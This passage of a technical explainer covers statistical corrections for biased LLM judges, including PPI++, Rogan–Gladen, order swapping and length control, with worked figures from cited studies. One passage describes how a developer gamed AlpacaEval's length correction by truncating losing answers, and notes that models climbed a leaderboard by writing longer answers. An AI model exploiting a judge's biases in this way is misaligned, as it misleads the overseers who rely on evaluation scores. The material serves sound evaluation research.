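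If the judge returns a graded score, an overseer can get a better estimate by using the score itself than by reducing it to pass or fail. Chen and colleagues convert each score to the average human label for that score, then use the calibration set to remove any remaining bias. In their simulations, this beat PPI++ when the relation between scores and labels was curved. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compared a similar method with Lee and colleagues' correction, using the same judge and number of trusted labels for both. The graded method needed far fewer labels for the same precision, even when $J$ was well above zero.

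### When the share of good outputs changes

PPI gains precision by assuming that the calibration set has the same mix of good and bad outputs as the test set. Suppose people labelled the calibration set when 75% of outputs were good, and the share has since fallen to 50%. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are still 0.9 and 0.7. The judge passed 75% of the old outputs, which happened to match the true rate, so PPI estimates no bias. It therefore leaves the judge's 60% pass rate on the new outputs uncorrected, although that is 10 points too high.

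PPI++ does worse, because it relies more on the old labels. The best weight for the old mix is 0.5, so the estimate is 75% + 0.5 × (60% − 75%), or 67.5%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 50%, since its formula contains nothing about the old mix except the judge's error rates. In general, the error that a change in mix adds to PPI is

$$(1 - J)(\theta_{\text{cal}} - \theta_{\text{test}}),$$

so it is small for a very good judge. Lee and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations that held the true rate at 50% and varied the share of good outputs in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout and PPI did not. Chen and colleagues leave changes of this kind to future work. *Causal Judge Evaluation* likewise recommends the Rogan–Gladen approach for people who can't control what is in their calibration set, despite its higher demand for labels.

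An overseer who can have people label a random sample of the outputs being evaluated should use PPI++. One who has to reuse older labels, or who deliberately included extra bad outputs in the labeled set, needs Rogan–Gladen.

Rogan–Gladen assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets, but whatever changes the mix of outputs may change these too. If developers fix a chatbot's obvious mistakes, the remaining ones are probably harder to spot, so specificity falls and the old calibration is out of date. Lee and colleagues suggest that when the judge's errors depend on something visible, such as the length of the answer, each group of outputs should be corrected separately and the results averaged. Reusing one calibration set for several models carries a similar risk. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found that PPI++ with separate labels for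 each model was the most dependable choice, but when the judge was very poor, as on a set of biology questions, PPI++'s intervals sometimes missed the true difference between models.

### When human labels are better used alone

In the example, an overseer who counted the 200 human labels and ignored the judge would have a smaller error than one who used Rogan–Gladen. To see when this happens, let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, so that

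$$\rho^2 = \frac{J^2\,\theta(1-\theta)}{p(1-p)}.$$

With a random calibration set of $m$ labels and an unlimited number of verdicts, the variances are

$$\text{labels alone: } \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{m}, \qquad \text{PPI++: } \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{m}(1-\rho^2), \qquad \text{Rogan–Gladen: } \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{m}\cdot\frac{1-\rho^2}{\rho^2}.$$

Rogan–Gladen beats the labels alone only if $\rho^2$ is above one half. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, $\rho$ is highest at a true pass rate of 50%. The judge's pass rate is then also 50%, so $\rho$ equals $J$. Even then, $J$ must be above $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.707, so sensitivity and specificity must both be above 0.854. This is Lee and colleagues' threshold of about 85%, which none of their seven judges reached on Chatbot Arena.

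Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest judges, came closest to the threshold, which suggests that better models could eventually reach it. Chatbot Arena is also a hard test because each vote comes from a single user, and even an excellent judge would fail to match many of those votes. GPT-4.1-mini missed the threshold there but met it on AlpacaEval when estimating GPT-4's win rate.

PPI++ has no such threshold. With the best weight, it is never less precise than the labels alone. A judge just good enough for Rogan–Gladen to match the precision of the labels alone gives PPI++ the precision of twice as many labels. But the overseer has to estimate the weight, so with few labels and a weak judge, PPI++ may bring no gain in practice.

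Chen and colleagues' test on real data seems to be such a case. They took 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena votes for each of three pairs of models, all including Claude Opus 4, and used 10% for calibration. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, with $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 for PPI and 27 to 30 for PPI++. These judges added nothing useful, because a standard 90% interval from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would be only about 24 to 26 points wide.

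### A judge no better than the model it judges

Overseers most want help with the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method that removes the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited verdicts.

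The correlation $\rho$ between verdicts and labels limits how much the judge can reduce the number of labels needed. If the variance under PPI++ is $1-\rho^2$ times that of the labels alone, then $n$ labels combined with the verdicts give the same precision as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ labels alone. Dorner and colleagues show that when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates, $\rho$ is too low for the factor $1/(1-\rho^2)$ to exceed two.

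Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. A judge answers the same questions, also gets 90 right, and passes the model's answer whenever the two agree. Its verdicts are wrong on the ten questions it answers incorrectly. In the best case, the model got all ten of those right, so the judge catches all ten of the model's mistakes but also fails ten correct answers, and half of its failing verdicts are wrong. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the true grades, $\rho^2$, is 0.44, so each human label is as informative as 1.8 labels used without the judge.

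If the judge instead shares five of the model's ten mistakes, it catches only the other five, and each label is worth just 1.25. Its verdicts are right 90% of the time in both cases. As Dorner and colleagues point out, a judge's rate of agreement with people therefore doesn't determine how many labels it can save. It doesn't determine the judge's bias either, since a judge with 85% agreement can give a pass rate up to 15 points too high or too low.

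The threshold for Rogan–Gladen was also a $\rho^2$ of one half. So with a random calibration set, Rogan–Gladen cannot improve on the human labels alone for any model at least as accurate as the judge.

The theorem assumes that human labels are a simple yes or no, that people label a random sample of the outputs, and that the estimate is unbiased. The limit therefore doesn't cover methods that accept a small bias in exchange for less noise. A slightly weaker version of the result allows graded verdicts from the judge. The limit also may not apply when the judge has the correct solution, because it may then mark answers far more accurately than it could produce them.

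In experiments on MT-Bench and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, Dorner and colleagues found that using a judge usually saved fewer human labels than the theorem allows. It cut the number of human labels needed by more than half only when one of the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

A judge can be worth using even if it saves less than half of the human labels. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) used a form of PPI++ to estimate what share of a shopping search engine's top four results were relevant. With 30 human-labelled searches alone, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 searches reduced it to 3.50, about what 48 labelled searches would have achieved alone.

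Those verdicts cost $946, or roughly $50 for each labelled search saved. Claude 3 Haiku, a cheaper model, saved about ten labelled searches for $79. But Divekar found that 3,000 verdicts gave almost the same precision as 60,000, which would cut Sonnet's total cost to about $47. In a separate trial on a live search system, the method picked the best of three versions using 100 human labels. A later test on customers confirmed the choice, with daily sales about 4% higher than under the existing version.

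### Limiting the judge's error rates

The methods above aim for no bias. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept a little bias to reduce noise. They start from maximum likelihood, which estimates the true pass rate and the judge's sensitivity and specificity by finding the values that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable. In large samples this is as precise as PPI++. With few labels, though, it can produce implausible error rates, so they allow only values within set limits.

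The limits could come from outside knowledge, such as earlier tests of the same judge. In their experiments, Shen and colleagues instead calculated them from the labels, using the range with a 75% probability of containing each error rate. For a judge that passed 90 of 100 good outputs and failed 70 of 100 bad ones, the limits are about 86% and 93% for sensitivity and about 64% and 75% for specificity. The ranges narrow as labels accumulate.

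This version cut the squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, on tasks that included estimating how often a model produced unsafe answers. About 10% more human labels would have had the same effect. The gains were larger when the researchers grouped the outputs by the judge's confidence and fitted each group separately. On the unsafe answers, that cut the squared error by more than 30% when labels were scarce. They used the same labels to set the limits and to fit the model, and their mathematical results don't cover this reuse.

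Their theory instead covers the simpler case in which the overseer fixes the error rates at exact values, and shows what happens if those values are wrong. In the running example, knowing the true sensitivity and specificity would reduce the standard error from PPI++'s 2.9 points to 2.1. Fixing the specificity too high or too low would bias the estimate, and more data would not remove that bias. With 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels, the estimate would still be more accurate than PPI++'s if the specificity were off by up to about 4 points. With ten times as many of both, the specificity would have to be within about 1.2 points of the truth.

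## Correcting for answer length and answer order

A pass-rate correction uses the same two error rates for every output. When a judge compares two answers, an overseer can adjust the correction for each comparison, because answer order and answer length, two common sources of bias, are always visible. Order has nothing to do with quality, so any effect it has on the verdict is an error. Length is harder to correct for, since an answer may be longer because it is better.

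### Swapping the two answers

The usual remedy for order bias is to judge each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. The calculation is simplest in log-odds. If a judge picks an answer with probability $p$, the log-odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero at 50%, positive above that and negative below. Suppose answer X has a true advantage of $a$ over answer Y, and coming first adds a bonus of $b$. The log-odds that the judge picks X are then

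$$\ell_{\text{first}} = a + b, \qquad \ell_{\text{second}} = a - b,$$

depending on whether X comes first or second. Adding the equations gives the advantage and subtracting them gives the bonus:

$$a = \frac{\ell_{\text{first}} + \ell_{\text{second}}}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{\ell_{\text{first}} - \ell_{\text{second}}}{2}.$$

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove an equivalent result in *BayesJudge* and show that it still holds when the judge can declare a tie. They also point out that verdicts from only one order can't separate the two quantities, because a judge that strongly favours X when X comes first may be responding to X's quality or to its position.

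If answer X has a true advantage of 0.5 in log-odds, a judge with no order bias would pick it 62% of the time. A judge that adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first would pick X 82% of the time when X is first (log-odds of 1.5) and 38% of the time when it is second (log-odds of −0.5). Averaging the two log-odds gives 0.5, which recovers the true 62%, while averaging the two rates gives 60%.

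The 2-point shortfall arises because probabilities change more slowly near 0% and 100%, and it grows with the bias. With a bonus of 3, the judge picks X 97% of the time when X comes first and 8% when it comes second, which averages to 52%. The average is always on the same side of 50% as the true rate, so it still identifies the better answer, but it understates the difference, as a judge with a compressed scale does.

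To average log-odds, the overseer needs the judge's probabilities for each pair. Some judge models report them, and otherwise the overseer can estimate them by running the judge many times in each order. Pooling many pairs into one overall win rate for each order and then averaging the log-odds of the two rates doesn't fully correct the bias. Suppose a model has an advantage of 3 on half the pairs and −2 on the other half, again with a bonus of 1. An unbiased judge would prefer it 53.6% of the time. Averaging the pooled rates gives 54.5%, and averaging their log-odds gives 54.6%.

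Order bias is one of the easiest biases to correct. Judging each pair of answers in both orders requires no human labels, and the advantage of being first can vary between pairs because swapping estimates it separately for each one. The main assumption is that, within a pair, being first helps either answer equally.

### What to do when the verdict flips

In practice, an overseer often has only one verdict from each order, and the two may disagree. The table shows the average result that several ways of handling this would give for the example pair.

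| Method | Share of wins for X |
|---|---|
| X always first | 82% |
| X always second | 38% |
| One verdict, in random order | 60% |
| Both orders, with a disagreement counted as half a win each | 60% |
| Both orders, with disagreements dropped | 73% |
| Both orders, with log-odds averaged | 62% |
| Judge with no order bias | 62% |

Dropping disagreements exaggerates X's lead and discards 58% of the comparisons. The judge picks X in both orders 31% of the time and Y in both orders 11% of the time, so X wins 73% of the consistent verdicts. If the two verdicts are independent, dropping disagreements doubles the log-odds from 0.5 to 1, however large the bonus is. Counting each disagreement as half a win for each answer gives exactly the average of X's win rates in the two orders.

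Some evidence suggests that verdicts are less trustworthy when they flip after the answers are swapped. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, whose reference labels record which answer is correct. Verdicts from one order matched the reference on 60% to 69% of the pairs where the judge chose the same answer in both orders, and on 47% to 51% of the pairs where its choice flipped. A figure near 50% on the flipped pairs mainly shows that neither order is better than the other, because a judge that picks a different answer in each order must be right in one of them.

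A flipped verdict can also contain useful evidence. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges had to choose between a machine-learning research design and a version with a planted flaw, and they often chose the sound design in only one of the two orders. Another model then checked the explanations for those correct choices. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible order effects, but its explanations for those choices identified the planted flaw 92% of the time. An overseer could use that information by reading both explanations instead of just recording a tie.

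In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested counting a verdict as a tie if it flips when the answers are swapped. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, where human labels can also be ties, this raised agreement with those labels by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points across five judges. On 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other only looks appealing, it reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Much of that loss comes from the scoring, since a tie is always wrong on LLMBar. If each tie had counted as half right, each judge's score would have equalled its average accuracy over the two orders.

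Randomising the order needs only one call per pair and turns order bias into noise, which shrinks as the overseer averages over more pairs. In the example, the random order causes about a fifth of the variance of a single verdict. Swapping removes that fifth but takes two calls, so the same budget covers only half as many pairs. With a bonus of this size, swapping gives a more precise average only if the win rates of individual pairs have a standard deviation below about 22 points, which is unlikely when many pairs have an obvious winner. Randomising is therefore usually better for comparing two systems, and swapping for deciding a particular pair.

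A fixed answer order can make a test useless. RewardBench, a benchmark for models that score answers, stores the better answer first in every pair, so a judge that always picked the first answer would get a perfect score. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, shuffled the order before testing their judges on RewardBench.

### Recalibrating without human labels

A third approach adjusts the judge's probabilities. Li, Chu and colleagues (2024) argue in *CalibraEval* that dropping flips or calling them ties wastes information. They also correct a related bias, in which a judge favours the label "A" whichever answer has it.

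For each pair, they record the probability that the judge gives to label A in three versions of the prompt. Call it $s_0$ in the original version, $s_1$ when the answers change places but keep their labels, and $s_2$ when the answers change places and the labels stay put, so that A now refers to the other answer. They then search for an increasing curve $g$ that converts these into adjusted probabilities, by minimising the sum over all pairs of

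$$[g(s_0) + g(s_2) - 1]^2 + [g(s_0) - g(s_1)]^2 - \lambda[g(s_0) - g(s_2)]^2.$$

The first term is based on the rule that if A has a 70% chance of winning, it should have a 30% chance when the label A is moved to the other answer. The second term penalises any change in probability when an answer changes position but keeps its label. A curve that turned every probability into 50% would satisfy both terms perfectly, so the third term rewards the curve for giving the two answers different probabilities. None of the terms requires knowing which answer is better.

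CalibraEval helped weak judges more than strong ones. Li and colleagues measured agreement between the versions with a kappa statistic. Averaged over three benchmarks, kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.39 for Llama 3 8B, but only from 0.781 to 0.785 for GPT-4o. Accuracy rose too, for example from 65.3% to 67.1% for GPT-3.5 on RewardBench. Once the overseer has fitted the curve to a sample, each new pair needs only one call to the judge. However, one curve can't remove an order effect that varies between pairs.

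The method also depends on accurate probabilities. One way to get them that takes little compute is to look at the first word or symbol the judge would produce, without letting it write anything. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that this shortcut overstated order bias in every condition they tested. Three Qwen3 judges did not begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, and when forced to give one, they chose whichever answer came first. The shortcut shifted measured order bias by 42 points but changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so an overseer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

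### Predicting the verdict at equal length

To correct for length, the overseer has to estimate what the judge would have decided if both answers had been equally long. The overseer can't vary length the way they can swap the order of the answers, because lengthening an answer changes its content.

The best-known method comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Both the baseline and the judge were versions of GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily length could change the results. GPT-4 Turbo beat its own standard answers 64.3% of the time when told to answer in as much detail as possible, but only 22.9% of the time when told to be concise.

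Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the model's answer is

$$\text{logistic}\left(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta)}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\right),$$

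where the logistic function converts log-odds into a probability. The first term is the overall difference in quality between the two models. In the second, $\Delta$ is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function flattens out, so that a difference of two standard deviations counts only slightly more than a difference of one. In the third, $\gamma_x$ measures how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and the $\psi$ terms allow that difficulty to affect the two models differently.

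To predict the win rate at equal length, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average over the instructions:

$$\text{win rate at equal length} = 100 \times \text{average over } x \text{ of } \text{logistic}\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big).$$

Suppose two models are equally good, the length effect is 0.6, and one model's answers are always one standard deviation longer. The length term is 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.46, so the longer answers win 61% of the time. Without the length term, the predicted win rate is 50%.

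The correction made AlpacaEval much less sensitive to instructions about length. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate now ranged from 41.9% with concise answers to 51.6% with detailed ones. Across several models, the normalised standard deviation of the win rate under concise, standard and detailed prompts fell from 25% to 10%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though this improvement is uncertain (p = 0.07).

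Two simpler corrections did less well. One computes separate win rates for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's and averages them. The other divides the win rate by a function of the length difference. Their correlations with Chatbot Arena were 0.95 and 0.96, and the spread across prompts fell only to 15%.

A developer could also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Since nearly all the losing answers were now short, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a high win rate at equal length. The model's win rate was 3.7% before correction and 25.9% after. Penalising large length effects in the regression reduced the corrected rate to 12.2% and barely changed the win rates of ordinary models.

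Chatbot Arena soon adopted a similar method for its human votes, which LMSYS introduced in *Does style matter?* in August 2024. The site already ranked models with a logistic regression that gives each model a strength, as Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They added terms for differences in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. They divided the length difference by the combined length of both answers, so a difference between 20 and 40 words counts for far more than one between 500 and 520.

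Length had the largest effect of the four. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. People therefore seem to favour long answers too, which makes it harder to use Arena votes as a standard for an AI judge.

### When the longer answer deserves to win

The main objection to these methods is that a longer answer may be better because of what the extra words contain. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this about their own method, giving the example that step-by-step explanation might make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a later extension of the method to emotional tone, has the same limitation, because better answers may also tend to be more positive.

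*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* makes the objection more precise by splitting the win rate into two parts. "Desirability" covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. "Information mass" is the amount of information in an answer. In the paper's controlled experiments, length affected verdicts through information mass. Users often want this information. If the 0.6 length effect in the earlier example came entirely from more complete answers, the model with longer answers would deserve its 61%, and the correction would wrongly reduce it to 50%.

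One reply is that the correction brought AlpacaEval closer to human votes. If length had mostly been a sign of merit, removing its effect should have reduced that agreement. This suggests that the judge gave length more weight than Arena's voters did, but not that length should have no effect on scores.

Another reason to correct for length is that developers can exploit a judge's preference for long answers. AlpacaEval's creators originally did not correct for length because people in their data showed a similar preference. They changed their minds after models began to climb the leaderboard by writing more. *Style Outweighs Substance* also found that judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment, which is a further reason to be cautious about those preferences.

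An overseer who treats human labels as the standard can remove only the part of the length effect that exceeds the effect in those labels. This means estimating the effect of length on the human labels, $\phi_H$, and on the judge's verdicts, $\phi_J$, then subtracting the difference, $\phi_J - \phi_H$. If $\phi_H$ is 0.2 and $\phi_J$ is 0.6, people would prefer the longer model in the example 54% of the time, compared with 61% for the raw judge and 50% after full correction. This approach requires human labels on pairs with a range of length differences, and it keeps any unjustified preference for length that the raters have.

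A more direct way to separate length from merit is to control what the extra words contain. Soumik did this with two sets of answer pairs. In 50 pairs, the longer answer expanded the original to about 2.8 times its length and was written to add elaboration but no new facts. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a complete answer cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that scores only quality should ignore or penalise the padding in the first set but prefer the complete answer in the second.

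All five judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time in the second set, but they differed on padding. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured it, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version. A regression on ordinary answers could show that longer answers win under all of these judges. Some of that effect would be a preference for padding in Llama's case, but in Claude's it might all be a preference for complete answers, in which case removing it would make the results worse.

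### How large the biases are now

Soumik measured each bias on pairs of answers where the right verdict was a tie, as the share of verdicts for one kind of answer minus the share for the other. The table gives the results for padding and for markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. It also shows how agreement with human or reference labels changed under a combined strategy, in which the judge scores several criteria, reasons step by step and compares the answers in both orders.

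| Judge | Preference for padding | Preference for markdown | Combined strategy, MT-Bench | Combined strategy, LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | +4.5 points | −13.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | −0.5 | −7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | +7.5 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | +0.7 | −8.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | +11.5 | +4.0 |

Formatting was the stronger of the two biases for every judge except Llama, whose preference for padding was slightly larger. Four of the five judges also favored formatting more than people did. On 30 of the pairs, two people preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, so by the human standard it needs no correction for formatting.

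Soumik found an order bias of at most 0.04 in any of the five judges and concluded that the problem is now negligible. But the test used pairs of identical answers, and a judge that detects this can declare a tie. Norman and colleagues used different answers, from MT-Bench, and found larger effects. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first answer at a rate 12.5 percentage points away from 50%, and Qwen 3 8B at a rate 19.2 points away. Both judges gave almost the same verdicts when run again, so repeated runs would not have exposed the bias. Among newer models, the distance from 50% was 8.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6.

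A small average order bias can also hide many flipped verdicts that cancel out. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Opus 4.6 gave the same verdict in both orders on only 87.4% of 500 pairs from Chatbot Arena, though some of the flips may be run-to-run noise. In Yagubyan's experiment, GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict favoured the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which is close to an even split, yet order had a statistically significant effect on 24 of the 29. Subtracting the average bias would do little to correct a judge like this, whereas swapping the order corrects each question separately.

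In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models showed a similar pattern when they decided legal cases after reading arguments from both sides. Eight of them significantly favoured one position in the order, but reversing the order also changed some outcomes in ways that a consistent preference could not explain.

Estimates of length bias disagree even more. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts on MT-Bench, where all 21 judges had values below 0.011. The correlation for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.0025, although it was one of the judges that strongly favoured Soumik's padded answers. Both results could be right, because ordinary answers differ in many ways besides length, and a bias towards padding would not show up in the correlation if the longer answers in the sample happened to be slightly worse.

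In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) deliberately set length against quality. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, takes pairs with a known better answer and adds a misleading feature, usually by rewriting the worse answer to make it longer, better formatted or more confident. It covers 12 biases and measures the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. For length, that share ranged from 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 74% for Auto-J, a model trained as a judge. Formatting and answer order also remained a problem, and neither training as a judge nor high accuracy on the original pairs guaranteed resistance to these biases.

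These figures include some ordinary noise. Across all 12 biases, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts (10.2% of its correct ones) changed from right to wrong, but 291 changed from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points. GPT-3.5's changes were much more one-sided, with 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right. JudgeBiasBench did not test the newest models.

### Telling or training a judge to ignore length and order

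The simplest alternative to a statistical correction is to tell the judge not to be biased, but this has a mixed record. When Li, Chu and colleagues told six judges to ignore order, length and labels, average agreement across swapped versions dropped for five of them.

Yin and colleagues tested two prompting methods on Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B. Warning the judge about the specific bias helped considerably with fake citations, raising Gemma's accuracy from 51% to 75%. On length, the warning changed accuracy by only about 1 point in either direction, and it made Opus slightly less consistent across answer orders. Asking the judge to critique its first verdict for bias and then decide again worked better, improving 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias. Gemma's accuracy on length, for example, rose from 76.4% to 91.6%. The exception was gpt-oss-120b's consistency across answer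 orders, which fell from 80.0% to 78.2%.

In the length test, the correct answer is always the short one, so a judge that overcorrects and penalises length would still score well. Naming the bias also gives the judge a hint. When Yin and colleagues asked Opus to look for "any systematic bias", its accuracy on the length test rose by 0.8 points, compared with 4.6 when they named the bias. On the order test, where the judge should favour neither position, the general prompt worked just as well as the specific one.

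Overcorrection has happened in practice. Yang, Bao and colleagues, in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, trained separate models to detect biased verdicts and prompt the judge to reconsider. A version trained only on yes/no labels did well on the original length test, but its accuracy at detecting bias fell to zero on a new set where the longer answer was always correct, because it had learned to treat a verdict for the longer answer as a sign of bias. A version that also learned to write out its reasoning stayed accurate on the new set. With its help, GPT-4o's accuracy on the original test rose from 71.6% to 91.2%.

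However, that detector did not transfer well to newer judges. When Yin and colleagues tested it on their three models, it still helped with length. But it made all three judges less consistent on order, even though order was part of its training. Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%.

Another option is to train the judge itself. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on examples in which the worse answer had a misleading feature. Such features overturned 26.9% of the judge's correct verdicts before training and 10.8% after it. The same training without those examples reduced the share to 20.7%. Part of the improvement may be overcorrection, because the trained judge was more accurate on the altered pairs (77.4%) than on the originals (72.1%), and a judge that ignored the features should do about equally well on both. It also scored 0.7 to 3.7 points lower on four general benchmarks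 than the judge trained without those examples.

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes a training stage that teaches a judge to give the same verdict when the order, length or format of the answers changes. The full training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's agreement with human labels from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the debiasing stage, agreement still reached 75.7%, so most of the gain came from the rest of the training.

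### A separate correction for each judge and task

Some judges prefer longer answers and others prefer shorter ones, so a correction estimated on one judge can make another more biased. The average preference for padding across Soumik's five judges was +0.18. If an overseer subtracted that average from every judge's preference, Llama would still favour padding by 0.26, and Claude's preference for shorter answers would strengthen from −0.12 to −0.30. An overseer who switches judges therefore needs to estimate the correction again, even when the answers are the same.

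The evidence that Claude prefers shorter answers is weak. With 50 pairs, its score of −0.12 means that it chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one, which could easily be chance. The gap of 0.56 between Claude and Llama is much too large to be chance, so the judges clearly need different corrections. But the data don't establish that Claude's correction should go in the opposite direction. Measuring a preference to within 0.1 could take about 400 pairs. People would have to check that the padding adds nothing of value, but not decide which answer is better.

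The best correction also depends on the task. The combined strategy improved Llama's agreement with human labels by 4.5 points on MT-Bench but reduced its accuracy by 13 points on LLMBar. Telling the judge to reason step by step, without swapping the answers, raised its LLMBar accuracy by 4 points. An overseer who had tested only on MT-Bench would have chosen the combined strategy for both benchmarks.

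## When the bias differs between the models being judged

An overseer who compares ten models and collects 200 human labels for each needs 2,000 labels, plus 200 more for each new version. Estimating the judge's error rates on one model and reusing them for the other nine would take only 200. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction works with reused error rates as long as the judge's verdict depends only on whether an output is good, not on which model wrote it.

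PPI++ can't use this shortcut because it needs labels on the outputs of the model it is evaluating. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, James Fiedler of the jobs site Indeed examines how much damage the shortcut does when the judge's bias differs between models.

### How a mismatch becomes a false lead

Suppose the overseer labels outputs from model B and uses B's error rates to correct the pass rate of model A. With unlimited data, Fiedler shows that the estimate of A's true pass rate is off by

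$$\frac{\theta_A\,(Se_A - Se_B) - (1-\theta_A)(Sp_A - Sp_B)}{J_B}.$$

The judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on model B has a $J_B$ of 0.6. If its specificity on model A is only 0.6, and half of A's outputs are good, A's corrected rate is too high by 0.5 × 0.1/0.6, or about 8 percentage points. With a $J_B$ of 0.2, the same difference in specificity would produce an error of 25 points. Collecting more labels on model B doesn't reduce this error.

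Switching to PPI++ and borrowing B's labels doesn't avoid the division by $J$. Even if the error rates are the same, the difference the judge reports is $J$ times the true one. To recover the true difference, the overseer has to set the PPI++ weight to $1/J$, which reduces the formula to Rogan–Gladen.

Fiedler proposes checking $J$ for each model, and the difference between them, $\Delta J$, before trusting a shared correction. In simulations with a true gap of 5 points between two models, a $\Delta J$ of only 0.05 made the shared correction's 95% intervals miss the truth too often, even at moderate $J$. With $J$ at 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw verdicts. PPI++ with separate labels for each model kept coverage close to 95% as $J$ varied.

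These simulations are a fairly mild test, because sensitivity and specificity always rise together, and the formula shows that the two effects then partly cancel. The worst case is a judge that is more lenient towards one model. If its sensitivity is 0.1 higher for that model and its specificity 0.1 lower, $\Delta J$ is zero, but the corrected rate is still off by $0.1/J$. An overseer should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately across models, as well as $J$.

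### Two models on four exam subjects

Fiedler also tested the methods on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. A judge then read their reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the right answer. Fiedler used the answer key in place of human labels and a random third of the questions as the calibration set.

The shared correction used labels on Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were an existing product and Gemma a possible replacement with no labelling budget. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the two models. Mistral Large was the judge. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

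| Subject | True difference | Raw verdicts | Shared Rogan–Gladen | Separate PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 (−1.4 to 6.4) | +12.6 (−7.1 to 37.4) | +1.1 (−7.7 to 10.3) |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 (5.6 to 12.8) | +20.8 (12.2 to 31.9) | +4.4 (−4.9 to 13.3) |

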